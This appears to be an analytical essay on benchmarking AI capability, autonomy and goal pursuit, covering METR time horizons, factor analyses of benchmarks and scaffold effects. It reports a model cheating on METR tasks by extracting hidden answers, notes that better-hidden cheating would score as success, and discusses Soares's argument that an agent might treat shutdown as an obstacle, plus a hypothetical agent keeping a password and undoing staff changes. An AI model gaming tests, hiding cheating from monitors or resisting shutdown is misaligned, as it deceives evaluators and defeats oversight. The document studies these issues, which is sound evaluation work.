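| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It solves the task honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if the cheating runs count as failures, 33% if they are left out and 67% if they count as successes. When this happens on many of the longest tasks, the choice between these scoring rules greatly changes the fitted horizon.

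Each scoring rule measures something different. Counting the cheating runs as failures measures how often the model succeeds without cheating. This can underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means. Leaving them out can bias the sample, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also left no data on several of the informative long tasks.

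METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model's horizon was roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating counted as failure. It would have been far ahead if cheating had counted as success.

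The case is good evidence for the claim about meaning, because METR could not measure capability without deciding how to treat a propensity to cheat. That decision can also affect a general factor, since METR's time horizons are among the inputs to the ECI. Once the runs are combined into a single number, nobody can tell from it whether a model is less able or merely cheats more.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating, and any cheating they miss counts as success, whichever scoring rule is used. A model that hid its cheating better would therefore get a longer time horizon. METR says it would become more concerned if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

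METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the task can change how often a model cheats. The tendency to cheat is therefore, like autonomy, partly a property of the whole system.

### Scaffold, permissions and supervision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision and define five levels of it, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model could do the database migration at any of these levels. With the user as operator, it would suggest a command only when asked. With the user as approver, it would work alone but ask before deleting anything. With the user as observer, it would do the whole job, and the user could only watch or stop it.

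These levels leave out efficacy, an agent's power to change its environment, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish from autonomy. An agent that can only read the old database may run unsupervised all week without altering anything, while one with an administrator's password can do great damage in one approved step.

Supervision can increase what a system achieves while reducing its autonomy. In the simple step model, an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. If a person reviews every step and corrects nine out of ten errors, the success rate rises to 90%. Removing the reviewer would make the system more autonomous but less successful, although the AI model and its benchmark scores would stay the same.

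The scaffold matters in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from a model's view reduced the harm done by its past mistakes, and a scaffold can do this without changing the model. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks and adjusts it to prevent failures unrelated to ability. But time horizons are not always very sensitive to these choices. When METR (2026) moved 14 models to a new test suite and new software for running it, the new estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals.

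Some evidence of how people use this freedom comes from OpenAI's researchers. The article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16.

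Someone with 16 agents can hardly check every action, so these agents probably work with less supervision than a single one would. Researchers may well trust agents with more work because the models have improved. Capability and autonomy would then rise together because people give more capable models more autonomy, and a company could prevent this by requiring approval for every action. OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so it would make little sense to give them the same autonomy on every task.

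### Does success on long tasks require wanting?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares rejects the separation drawn so far between being able to finish long tasks and having goals. He argues that an agent can't fully plan a difficult project in advance, because the world is too large and unpredictable. To succeed, it has to notice each obstacle, get past it and return to pursuing the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings or inner states. By this definition, an AI that succeeds at long projects without wanting anything would be close to a contradiction.

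He adds that the target need not be the one developers trained for or users asked for. A system that is good at removing obstacles might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

If Soares is right, a factor that predicts success on long tasks also gives some information about goal pursuit. His point is strongest for tasks like METR's debugging example, where an agent that got sidetracked by every new problem would never finish. It is much weaker for Sinha and colleagues' additions, which GPT-5 could continue for over 2,000 steps without meeting an obstacle. A benchmark of long tasks would therefore measure accuracy if the tasks were predictable, and would also measure the agent's ability to return to its target if they were full of surprises.

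The more important difficulty is deciding what counts as "wanting". Soares's definition requires only that an agent reach some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program meets this definition within the game, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. But it does nothing to stop someone from knocking the pieces over. Its pursuit of checkmate is very robust to the opponent's moves, but not to any other kind of obstacle.

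The same may be true of a language model that works on the migration. Suppose a scaffold prompts the model after every action with "What should happen next to get these records moved?" The whole system will keep returning to the migration and will count as wanting it. If the user replaces "moved" with "deleted", the system will pursue deletion just as persistently. This suggests that the goal comes from the prompt and that the model can pursue whatever goal it receives. Defenders of Soares can fairly reply that a model good enough to anticipate every obstacle might still have aims of its own, even if it obeys prompts in ordinary use. But they would need evidence for such aims other than success on the task.

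GPT-5.6 Sol provides some support for both sides. A model that extracts hidden answers from a test environment is finding a way around an obstacle, much as Soares would expect. But Sol's horizon under METR's usual scoring was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, while its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in its standard scaffold. If ability on long tasks determined how far a model would go to complete a task, models with similar horizons should cheat at similar rates. One noisy comparison can't settle this, but it fits the view that a model's ability and the limits on what it will do vary separately.

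A critical review that appears with Soares's essay calls the link between long tasks and wanting obvious, but gives three reasons why danger need not follow. An agent may also want to act honestly and helpfully, and these desires may outweigh its desire to finish the task. Its developers may find a way to make it pursue a goal without resisting them. And people can choose not to build fully autonomous agents, for instance by keeping a person involved in decisions. The reviewer thinks all three possibilities face plenty of difficulties.

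### Intelligence as achieving goals

A related argument starts from the definition of intelligence itself. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that view, a measure of general capability is a measure of goal achievement whether or not its designers intended this. Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

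Here π is an agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. No computer can calculate K exactly in general, so any practical test has to approximate the sum.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports such a test, in which several learning programs ran in a large sample of randomly generated environments. An agent that acted at random scored zero, simple learning methods did better, and the most elaborate program, MC-AIXI, scored highest in the longest runs. Its advantage was smaller in shorter runs, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

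All the learning programs in this test were designed to collect reward, so none of them gave up or preferred to do something else. Their scores differed because some learned better than others. The measure therefore ranks agents by how much they achieve. Like an ordinary success score, it can't distinguish an able agent that gives up from a weaker one that keeps going.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is reasonable, and under it intelligence involves goals. But the definition doesn't make a general factor a measure of autonomy, or of goal-directedness in the narrower sense.

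### Goals that outlast the task

Both arguments leave open how long a goal lasts. An agent might spend a week moving records to a new database, fix each problem that comes up, and stop after the last record. It has pursued a goal for that week but need not have one afterward. Another agent that wanted the new database to stay intact permanently might do the same work, then quietly keep its password and undo changes that the staff made later. Both would get full marks on a benchmark that stops at the end of the job.

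To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to interfere with the task. The evaluator could cancel the migration with half the records copied and see whether the agent stops. Another run could change the destination and check whether the agent drops the old one. A third could leave the agent running with working tools after it reports that the job is complete, and check whether it takes any further action. An agent that only pursues its assigned task should accept all of these changes, even if it had worked persistently through earlier problems. An agent that kept copying records after the cancellation would show a kind of persistence that its time horizon does not measure.

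## Do question-answering scores predict agentic performance?

Published evidence suggests that a general factor predicts how well models do on agentic benchmarks, at least across models released over several years. It could do so without measuring goal-directedness. The ideal test would fit the factor to static benchmarks alone and check how well it predicts agentic scores for models left out of the fit.

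### An early success

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected ordinary benchmark scores for 77 public models and extracted principal components. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. Within a model family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, a model's score on the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its training compute.

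To predict agentic scores, they took models trained to follow instructions and repeated the analysis on seven static benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics and programming. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$y = \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

Here y is the agentic score, S₁ to S₃ are the model's positions on the three components, and the fit supplies the constants β and α. (The full formula has one more scaling constant, which was 1 in most experiments.)

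The agentic scores came from AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the weaker 90% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. The predictions were accurate for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, even though these models scored more than 10 points higher than the models used to fit the curve.

Three predictions about two models can't establish a general rule. The curve also used three components, so the result better supports predicting from static benchmarks than predicting from a single factor. HumanEval, a static test in which a model writes short programs, had a large weight for both agentic collections. A coding test may predict little beyond tasks that involve code.

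The result is still informative because developers at the time trained models mainly on language and code, and Ruan and colleagues describe it as uncertain whether that training would carry over to tasks with many actions. Static and agentic scores were therefore less likely to rise together just because developers trained for both.

### Forecasts for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to predict benchmark scores, fitting each method to earlier models and testing it on later ones. It used 38 models and six static benchmarks. Predictions from the first principal component of the other benchmarks had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena (where people vote for the better of two replies), 10.2 for training computation and 14.6 for release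 date.

To forecast agentic benchmark scores, they used Elo because many leading models lacked a full set of static scores. They extrapolated the trend in Elo over time, then converted the predicted Elo into a benchmark score. Elo involves no long tasks and correlated fairly well with the first principal component (R² = 0.74), though it isn't a question-answering score.

The researchers ran 17 models on two of the three agentic benchmarks with a simple scaffold. The scaffold's prompt described each model as "resourceful and relentless" and as never giving up, which may have reduced differences in persistence between models. The researchers made one forecast from these results and another that included the best public results with any scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

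Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of people interested in AI.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffolds | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
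| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best scaffolds was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, models passed the expert level about a year before the forecast date of December 2026, but within the forecast's 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. However, their score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

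The simple-scaffold forecast has been less accurate. It predicted a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026 with a scaffold called Mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for gains from letting models reason for longer.

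These forecasts are only modest evidence that static ability predicts agentic success. Survey respondents forecast scores about as accurately on two of the benchmarks and much more accurately on RE-Bench. The forecast errors could also have arisen because Elo rose faster than expected or because the same Elo came to correspond to a higher agentic score. Only the second explanation would count against predicting agentic success from general ability. A more direct test would put the later models' actual Elo ratings into the old curve and compare the predicted agentic scores with the actual ones.

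### Correlations across years of models

Measuring correlations between benchmarks does not require forecasting future ability. Epoch AI compared the benchmarks in its public collection and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, though its page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too.

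The categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other") don't separate static benchmarks from agentic ones, so the 0.68 is not an estimate of how well one kind predicts the other. Some pairs may also have as few as five models in common, in which case only a perfect match in rank order would be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test. The ECI's median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks is even less useful here, because those benchmarks are among its inputs.

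Epoch AI also warns that wide ranges of release dates inflate the correlations. Its METR time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its Fiction.liveBench scores cover only models released since December 2024, so their rankings have more chance to differ.

A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose scores on two benchmarks rise with release date, and date accounts for the same share D of the variance in each. Then

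$$r = D + (1 - D)\,r_w$$

where r is the correlation across all models and r_w is the correlation that remains once date is taken into account. If D is 0.7 and r_w is only 0.1, the overall correlation is 0.73. It is also 0.73 if D is 0.1 and r_w is 0.7. In the first case, one score gives almost no help in choosing between two models released on the same day. In the second, it helps a lot. A median of 0.73 can't tell us which case we are in.

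### Adjusting for release date

Release-date adjustment tries to separate the two cases. The steps are those of Kearns's removal of model size, except that a straight line predicts each standardised score z_j from the release date d:

$$z_j = \beta_{0j} + \beta_{1j}\,d + r_j$$

The researcher then repeats the factor analysis on the remainders r_j. The general factor would disappear if it were only a shared trend over time, and its share of the variance would stay the same if it had nothing to do with time.

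Suppose scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations a month. A model from month 2 scores 0.3, which is 0.1 above the trend, and a model from month 12 scores 1.1, which is 0.1 below it. After adjusting for the trend, the older model looks better, although the newer one can do far more.

Adjustment may therefore also remove real progress, because newer models usually have better data, algorithms and training, and a capability factor should reflect those improvements. The adjusted scores show how a model compares with others of its time, which helps someone choose between current models. But a fall in the general factor after adjustment doesn't show that the removed part was spurious. Adjustment may also leave some of the trend in the scores, because a straight line misses any curve.

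### Zhu's two tests

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of this question. It uses Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Zhu kept the 421 model configurations that met a minimum data requirement. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

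Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks (GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench) "economic" because they resemble paid work. Zhu asks whether these four form a factor of their own, and whether several factors predict them better than a single index does.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, since the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57.

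Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor's scores (R² = 0.505). Zhu extracted three factors to measure how adjusting for release date changed the first factor's share of the common variance, because a single factor always accounts for 100% of it. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, but its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or a very large one.

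The size of the drop also depends on the sample. It was 24.1 points across 89 models with one configuration each, and 16.5 points across 58 configurations with known training computation. The starting share is uncertain too, since it rose from 74.5% to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of raw scores. The study gives good evidence that the general factor is associated with release date, but only a rough idea of how much of the factor would remain among models released at the same time.

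The three-factor solution after adjustment looks as though it contains an agentic factor:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Command-line jobs | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | Professional work products | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Hard command-line jobs | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge, with a penalty for false answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
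| τ³-Banking | Banking procedures | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult expert questions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | Research physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
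| IFBench | Following precise instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

All four work-like benchmarks load most heavily on the first factor, which Zhu interprets as agentic and realistic work. (A loading can slightly exceed 1 when factors correlate.) Zhu treats this pattern as exploratory because parallel analysis still supported only one factor after adjustment. The loadings are also imprecise, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench. "Agentic" is a doubtful name for the factor because AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, loads more heavily on it than τ³-Banking or τ²-Bench does.

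### How well the other benchmarks predict work-like scores

In the second test, Zhu predicted each work-like benchmark's scores from the other eleven. Zhu fitted the predictions on four-fifths of the configurations and checked them on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups until every configuration had been checked. Each time, Zhu re-estimated the factors from the training group alone.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained in held-out scores |
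|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| One index: the average of the other eleven scores | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors, timing and other model details | 80% |

The single index left 23% of the variance unexplained, while a model's age and size left 54% unexplained. This difference is the strongest evidence here against the claim about data.

Three factors predicted the work-like scores better than the single index, by a small but statistically clear margin, when Zhu used ridge regression, a linear method that limits extreme weights. With two methods based on decision trees, the index predicted better. The tree methods fitted the work-like scores less well, probably in part because 96 configurations are few for such flexible models. Under the linear methods, three factors also helped to predict the eight other benchmarks. The gain therefore suggests that one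 index misses some structure in the whole collection, not that work-like tasks need a factor of their own.

The 77% is for the average score, which is not strictly a factor score. The first of the three factors explained only 11% on its own, probably because the weights Zhu used to calculate the factor scores remove much of what the three correlated factors have in common. One dimension dominates the data, so a plain average is close to the general factor, and the 11% is poor evidence that general ability fails to predict agentic success.

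A more serious problem is that some of the eleven predictors were not static. They always included the other three work-like benchmarks and Terminal-Bench Hard, so the test doesn't isolate prediction from static scores. When the target was Terminal-Bench v2.1, for example, the predictors included a second set of command-line jobs. Zhu acknowledges that removing all the work-like benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, which the study did not run. That test would also need to exclude Terminal-Bench Hard.

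A rough calculation suggests how much this might matter. If a target correlates c with each of k predictors, and the predictors correlate r with each other, their average explains this share of the target's variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{k\,c^2}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If every correlation equals Zhu's average of 0.79, the formula gives 77% with all eleven predictors, the same as the observed figure, and 76% with only the seven static ones. If the static tests correlated 0.70 with the target instead of 0.79, the figure would fall to 60%. Zhu found that work-like benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with academic benchmarks as with each other, so static scores alone would probably still predict well across these 96 configurations. But this is an estimate from average correlations and can't replace the missing test.

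### Models released together

The same averages give a first guess at the correlation among models of the same age. Suppose release date explains 48% of the variance in the general factor, as in Zhu's linear fit, and affects the benchmarks only through that factor. Date would then explain about 38% of the variance in a typical benchmark, and adjusting for it would reduce an overall correlation of 0.79 to about 0.66, which is still fairly strong.

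But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost, and a large model will usually beat a small one on both static and agentic tests. Kearns found that controlling for model size also lowers correlations on static puzzles. A correlation of 0.66 among all the models released in one month would therefore not apply to the few leading models that a buyer or regulator most wants to compare.

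Among similar models, the correlation falls simply because the scores vary less. If static scores have a correlation of r with agentic scores across all models, and a chosen group varies only u times as much on the static tests, the correlation within that group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

provided the relationship between the scores is otherwise the same. With r at 0.8 and u at one third, r′ is 0.41. The static scores would then explain about 16% of the variance in agentic scores within the group, compared with 64% across all models.

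A general factor could not reliably predict how recent models rank on SWE-bench when their scores differ by only a few problems. In early 2026, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Claude Opus 4.5 was about one point ahead of its successor, Opus 4.6, on a SWE-bench leaderboard that gave every model the same system prompt. By September, the top three models in Vals AI's results were within 0.8 points of each other, or four of the benchmark's 500 problems.

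Differences in scaffolds can easily be larger than this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after upgrades to the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on text length. Individual models can also differ greatly from the general pattern. In Zhu's data, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than one standard deviation higher on GDPval than its other scores predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lower than predicted.

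General ability therefore does predict agentic performance when the models compared were released over several years. The relationship is probably weaker among leading models released within a few months of each other, but none of these studies measures that directly. A good test would be to run models of similar age and size with the same scaffold, on agentic tasks that none of them has nearly mastered, and see how well static scores alone predict the results.

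## General factors extracted from agentic benchmarks

In most of the collections described so far, static tests outnumber agentic ones. A collection of mostly agentic benchmarks might produce a different general factor. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026) builds such a collection by combining public results from 24 benchmarks with new runs on six more. The collection covers 11,891 tasks and 745 agents, where an agent is a model paired with a scaffold. The paper sorts the benchmarks into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, office and professional work, operating graphical interfaces, and function calling (choosing the right software tool and using it correctly).

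The collection also includes benchmarks that are not agentic, such as the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, in which a model writes code that must pass a set of tests. The research and reasoning group therefore combines exam questions with long research-engineering tasks.

### How much agentic benchmarks have in common

Krsteski and colleagues estimated each model's ability in each of the five groups, then ran a principal component analysis on the 55 models that had results in at least two groups. The first component accounted for 54.8% of the variance, and it took three components to reach 80%. When they used individual benchmarks instead of groups, the first component's share fell to between 25.0% and 33.5%, depending on the minimum number of models they required per benchmark. By comparison, Haznitrama and colleagues found that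 one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten mostly static benchmarks.

The share depends partly on the number of columns in the table. If k columns all correlate r with each other, the first component accounts for

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Five unrelated columns would already give 20%. By this formula, 54.8% across five groups corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. The tables of separate benchmarks had between 9 and 28 columns, so their average correlation would be between 0.16 and 0.31. Zhu's average correlation for twelve benchmarks was 0.79.

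Missing scores probably explain much of this gap. Most models had results on only a few benchmarks, and Krsteski and colleagues filled each gap with the average for that benchmark or group. A filled-in average adds nothing to the correlation between two benchmarks, but the real score next to it still adds to the variance. If n_j models took one benchmark, n_k took another and n_jk took both, a true correlation of r shrinks to roughly

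$$r_{\text{filled}} = r\,\frac{n_{jk}}{\sqrt{n_j\,n_k}}$$

If 100 models took a programming benchmark, 80 took a desktop benchmark and 20 took both, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.18.

The largest table in the analysis had 169 models and 28 benchmarks, or 4,732 cells. The whole corpus has only 1,063 pairings of an agent with a benchmark, so real scores can fill no more than about 22% of them. If those scores were scattered at random and every pair of benchmarks correlated 0.8, filling the gaps would cut the first component's share of the variance from 81% to 21%. The observed shares of 25.0% to 33.5% are therefore compatible with a strong general factor. The actual gaps aren't random, so this calculation can't recover the true share, but it shows that the low percentages are poor evidence that agentic benchmarks have little in common.

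The results look different when the same corpus is analysed without filled-in scores. Krsteski and colleagues did this with an item response model that gave each AI model one ability, and the resulting ranking of 74 models correlated 0.84 with the ECI's. Rankings based on only programming or only mathematics tasks agreed about equally well with the ECI's versions for those subjects.

Some of this agreement was inevitable because the ECI includes several of the same benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and both rankings cover models from different years. Still, a mostly agentic collection of benchmarks would be unlikely to rank models so similarly if success on agentic tasks depended on something quite different from general capability.

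*PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect the overlap. Repairing software takes planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper non-agentic tests already measure all three.

*APTBench* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Among the models it compared, scores on five general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, had weak and mostly negative correlations with scores on four agentic ones. The general benchmarks are old and strong models score near the maximum on them, so the remaining differences may be mostly noise. The negative correlations could also mean that some developers had prioritized agentic training over other things. Either way, general scores may be a poor guide to agentic performance when comparing similar models, which is also where the relationship should be weakest according to the previous section.

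### Separating the model from the scaffold

For each model and benchmark, Krsteski and colleagues kept only the scaffold with the best result. This is reasonable when estimating what a model can do at its best, but it favours models that people have tested with more scaffolds. Suppose a model's score varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten scaffolds will be about 7.7 points above the model's average, and the best of two about 2.8 points. A model tested with ten scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than an equally able one tested with two.

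The rule also lets one row of the table combine results from different scaffolds, so the row may not describe any system that someone could run. This hides how much a model's success depends on its scaffold. A model that finishes jobs in any scaffold can get the same score as one that finishes them only when the scaffold repeatedly prompts it to continue.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, keep the scaffold in the analysis. They give each model an ability θ_m, each scaffold an ability θ_s and each task a difficulty β_j, and add the two abilities together:

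$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

A model with an ability of 1.0 in a scaffold rated 0.5 should complete a task of difficulty 1.0 about 62% of the time. In a scaffold rated −0.5, the same model should complete it about 38% of the time. To estimate model ability and scaffold ratings separately, researchers need results for some models in several scaffolds and for some scaffolds with several models.

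Ge and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model and scaffold that were left out of the fitting data, though each model and each scaffold appeared there in other combinations. The formula ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ranking by each task's average success rate alone gave 85% and 84%.

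Ge and colleagues conclude that model ability and scaffold ability are independent and add up. Their predictions are good, but the evidence for addition in particular is weak. When they replaced the sum with whichever of the two abilities was larger, the ranking measure fell only from 0.939 to 0.937 in a related test. Because the measure barely distinguishes between the two formulas, it can't show that model and scaffold never interact.

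Differences in persistence should produce an interaction between model and scaffold. Suppose a scaffold sends the model back to work whenever it stops before a database migration is complete. This should help a model that tends to give up much more than one that would have continued anyway, but the additive formula gives both the same boost. Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which some models respond more strongly to scaffolds than others, and it predicted no better than the additive one. This is only weak evidence against large differences in persistence, because the measure is so insensitive.

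The method solves part of the problem by separating the scaffold's effect on success from the model's. But θ_m still combines everything about the model that affects success, including skill and persistence. Ge and colleagues also warn that the separation may fail as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

### Epoch AI's second component

Another way to look for an agentic factor is to examine what remains after the general one. Epoch AI did this with the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second was borderline under parallel analysis. Its largest weights, listed below, seem at first to contrast agentic work with other skills.

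| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Vision | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Vision | −0.35 |

A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all from Anthropic, including Claude Opus 4 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the component reflects Anthropic's priorities, especially its focus on coding agents. That explanation doesn't fit the weights perfectly, because SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents, is not among the benchmarks with large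 weights.

A high score on the component doesn't mean that a model is a good agent. Suppose, as a simplification, that the component were a model's standardised agentic score minus its standardised mathematics score. A model with 2.0 on agentic tasks and 2.5 on mathematics would get −0.5, while a much weaker model with 0.5 and −0.5 would get +1.0. This would explain how GPT-5 could be among the lowest five on the component even though it carried out five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet in the addition experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

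Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores could have strengthened the pattern. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which can exaggerate existing groups, and models from the same developer are often similar. Filling the gaps with averages would instead make benchmarks look less related than they are.

The component could still be meaningful even though it is linked to one developer. Anthropic may have trained its models to persist for longer or given them more practice with office software, and either would raise the same scores.

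Developer effects also appear in static tests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard of static tests. A model's contributor explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture or deployment category did. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues caution that the contributor category combines many things, including differences in training and documentation, so the 9% isn't a clean estimate of what developers do differently.

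### An ECI with four abilities

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a version of the ECI with four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark gives its own weight to each ability:

$$\text{expected score} = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_k\theta_k - b\Big)$$

Here θ_k is a model's level on ability k, a_k is the benchmark's loading on that ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score from guessing. The researchers fitted nine levels of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models. They named the four axes after the benchmarks that loaded most purely on them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Long tasks, such as the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, define the agentic axis.

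Three analyses suggest an agentic factor: this one, Epoch AI's second component, and Zhu's three-factor solution after adjusting for release date. This one has the clearest agentic dimension, but it depends heavily on assumptions. Real scores fill only 6% of the table, or about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced different axes. The researchers therefore constrained the fit so that experts placed at least as high as less skilled people on every axis, and they set it to favor solutions in which each new model in a family improves on the last.

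With both assumptions in place, all ten runs found the same axes. But four runs placed the human test-takers differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis, where the test-takers averaged 2.7 units lower. These four runs also placed 18 older or smaller models differently on that axis, though the leading models' positions hardly changed. The two sets of placements fit the scores equally well.

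The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version. This is good evidence that the whole table has more than one dimension, but the table includes people as well as models. Average people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse. No single ability can produce both patterns, so part of the improvement may come from differences between people and models rather than from differences among models.

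The legacy axis may reflect which models took which tests as much as any skill, because nobody had run the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly on a model released after mid-2024. The agentic axis could have a similar problem, since long agentic benchmarks tend to be recent and difficult.

### Is an agentic factor a measure of agency?

An agentic factor probably differs somewhat from the general one. Agentic benchmarks seem to share a modest amount of variance that the general factor does not explain, although no analysis has yet measured it reliably. Some such overlap is to be expected, since agentic tasks require using tools and recovering from errors, skills that exam questions hardly test.

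But this factor would not measure agency, because success rates alone can't show why some models succeed more often. Suppose that after removing general ability, every pair of agentic benchmarks still has a covariance of 0.20. A second factor with a loading of 0.45 on each benchmark would reproduce this, since 0.45² is about 0.20. The table shows three of the many ways the same covariance could arise.

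| Source of the shared variance | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Skill with tools | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Quality of the scaffold | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
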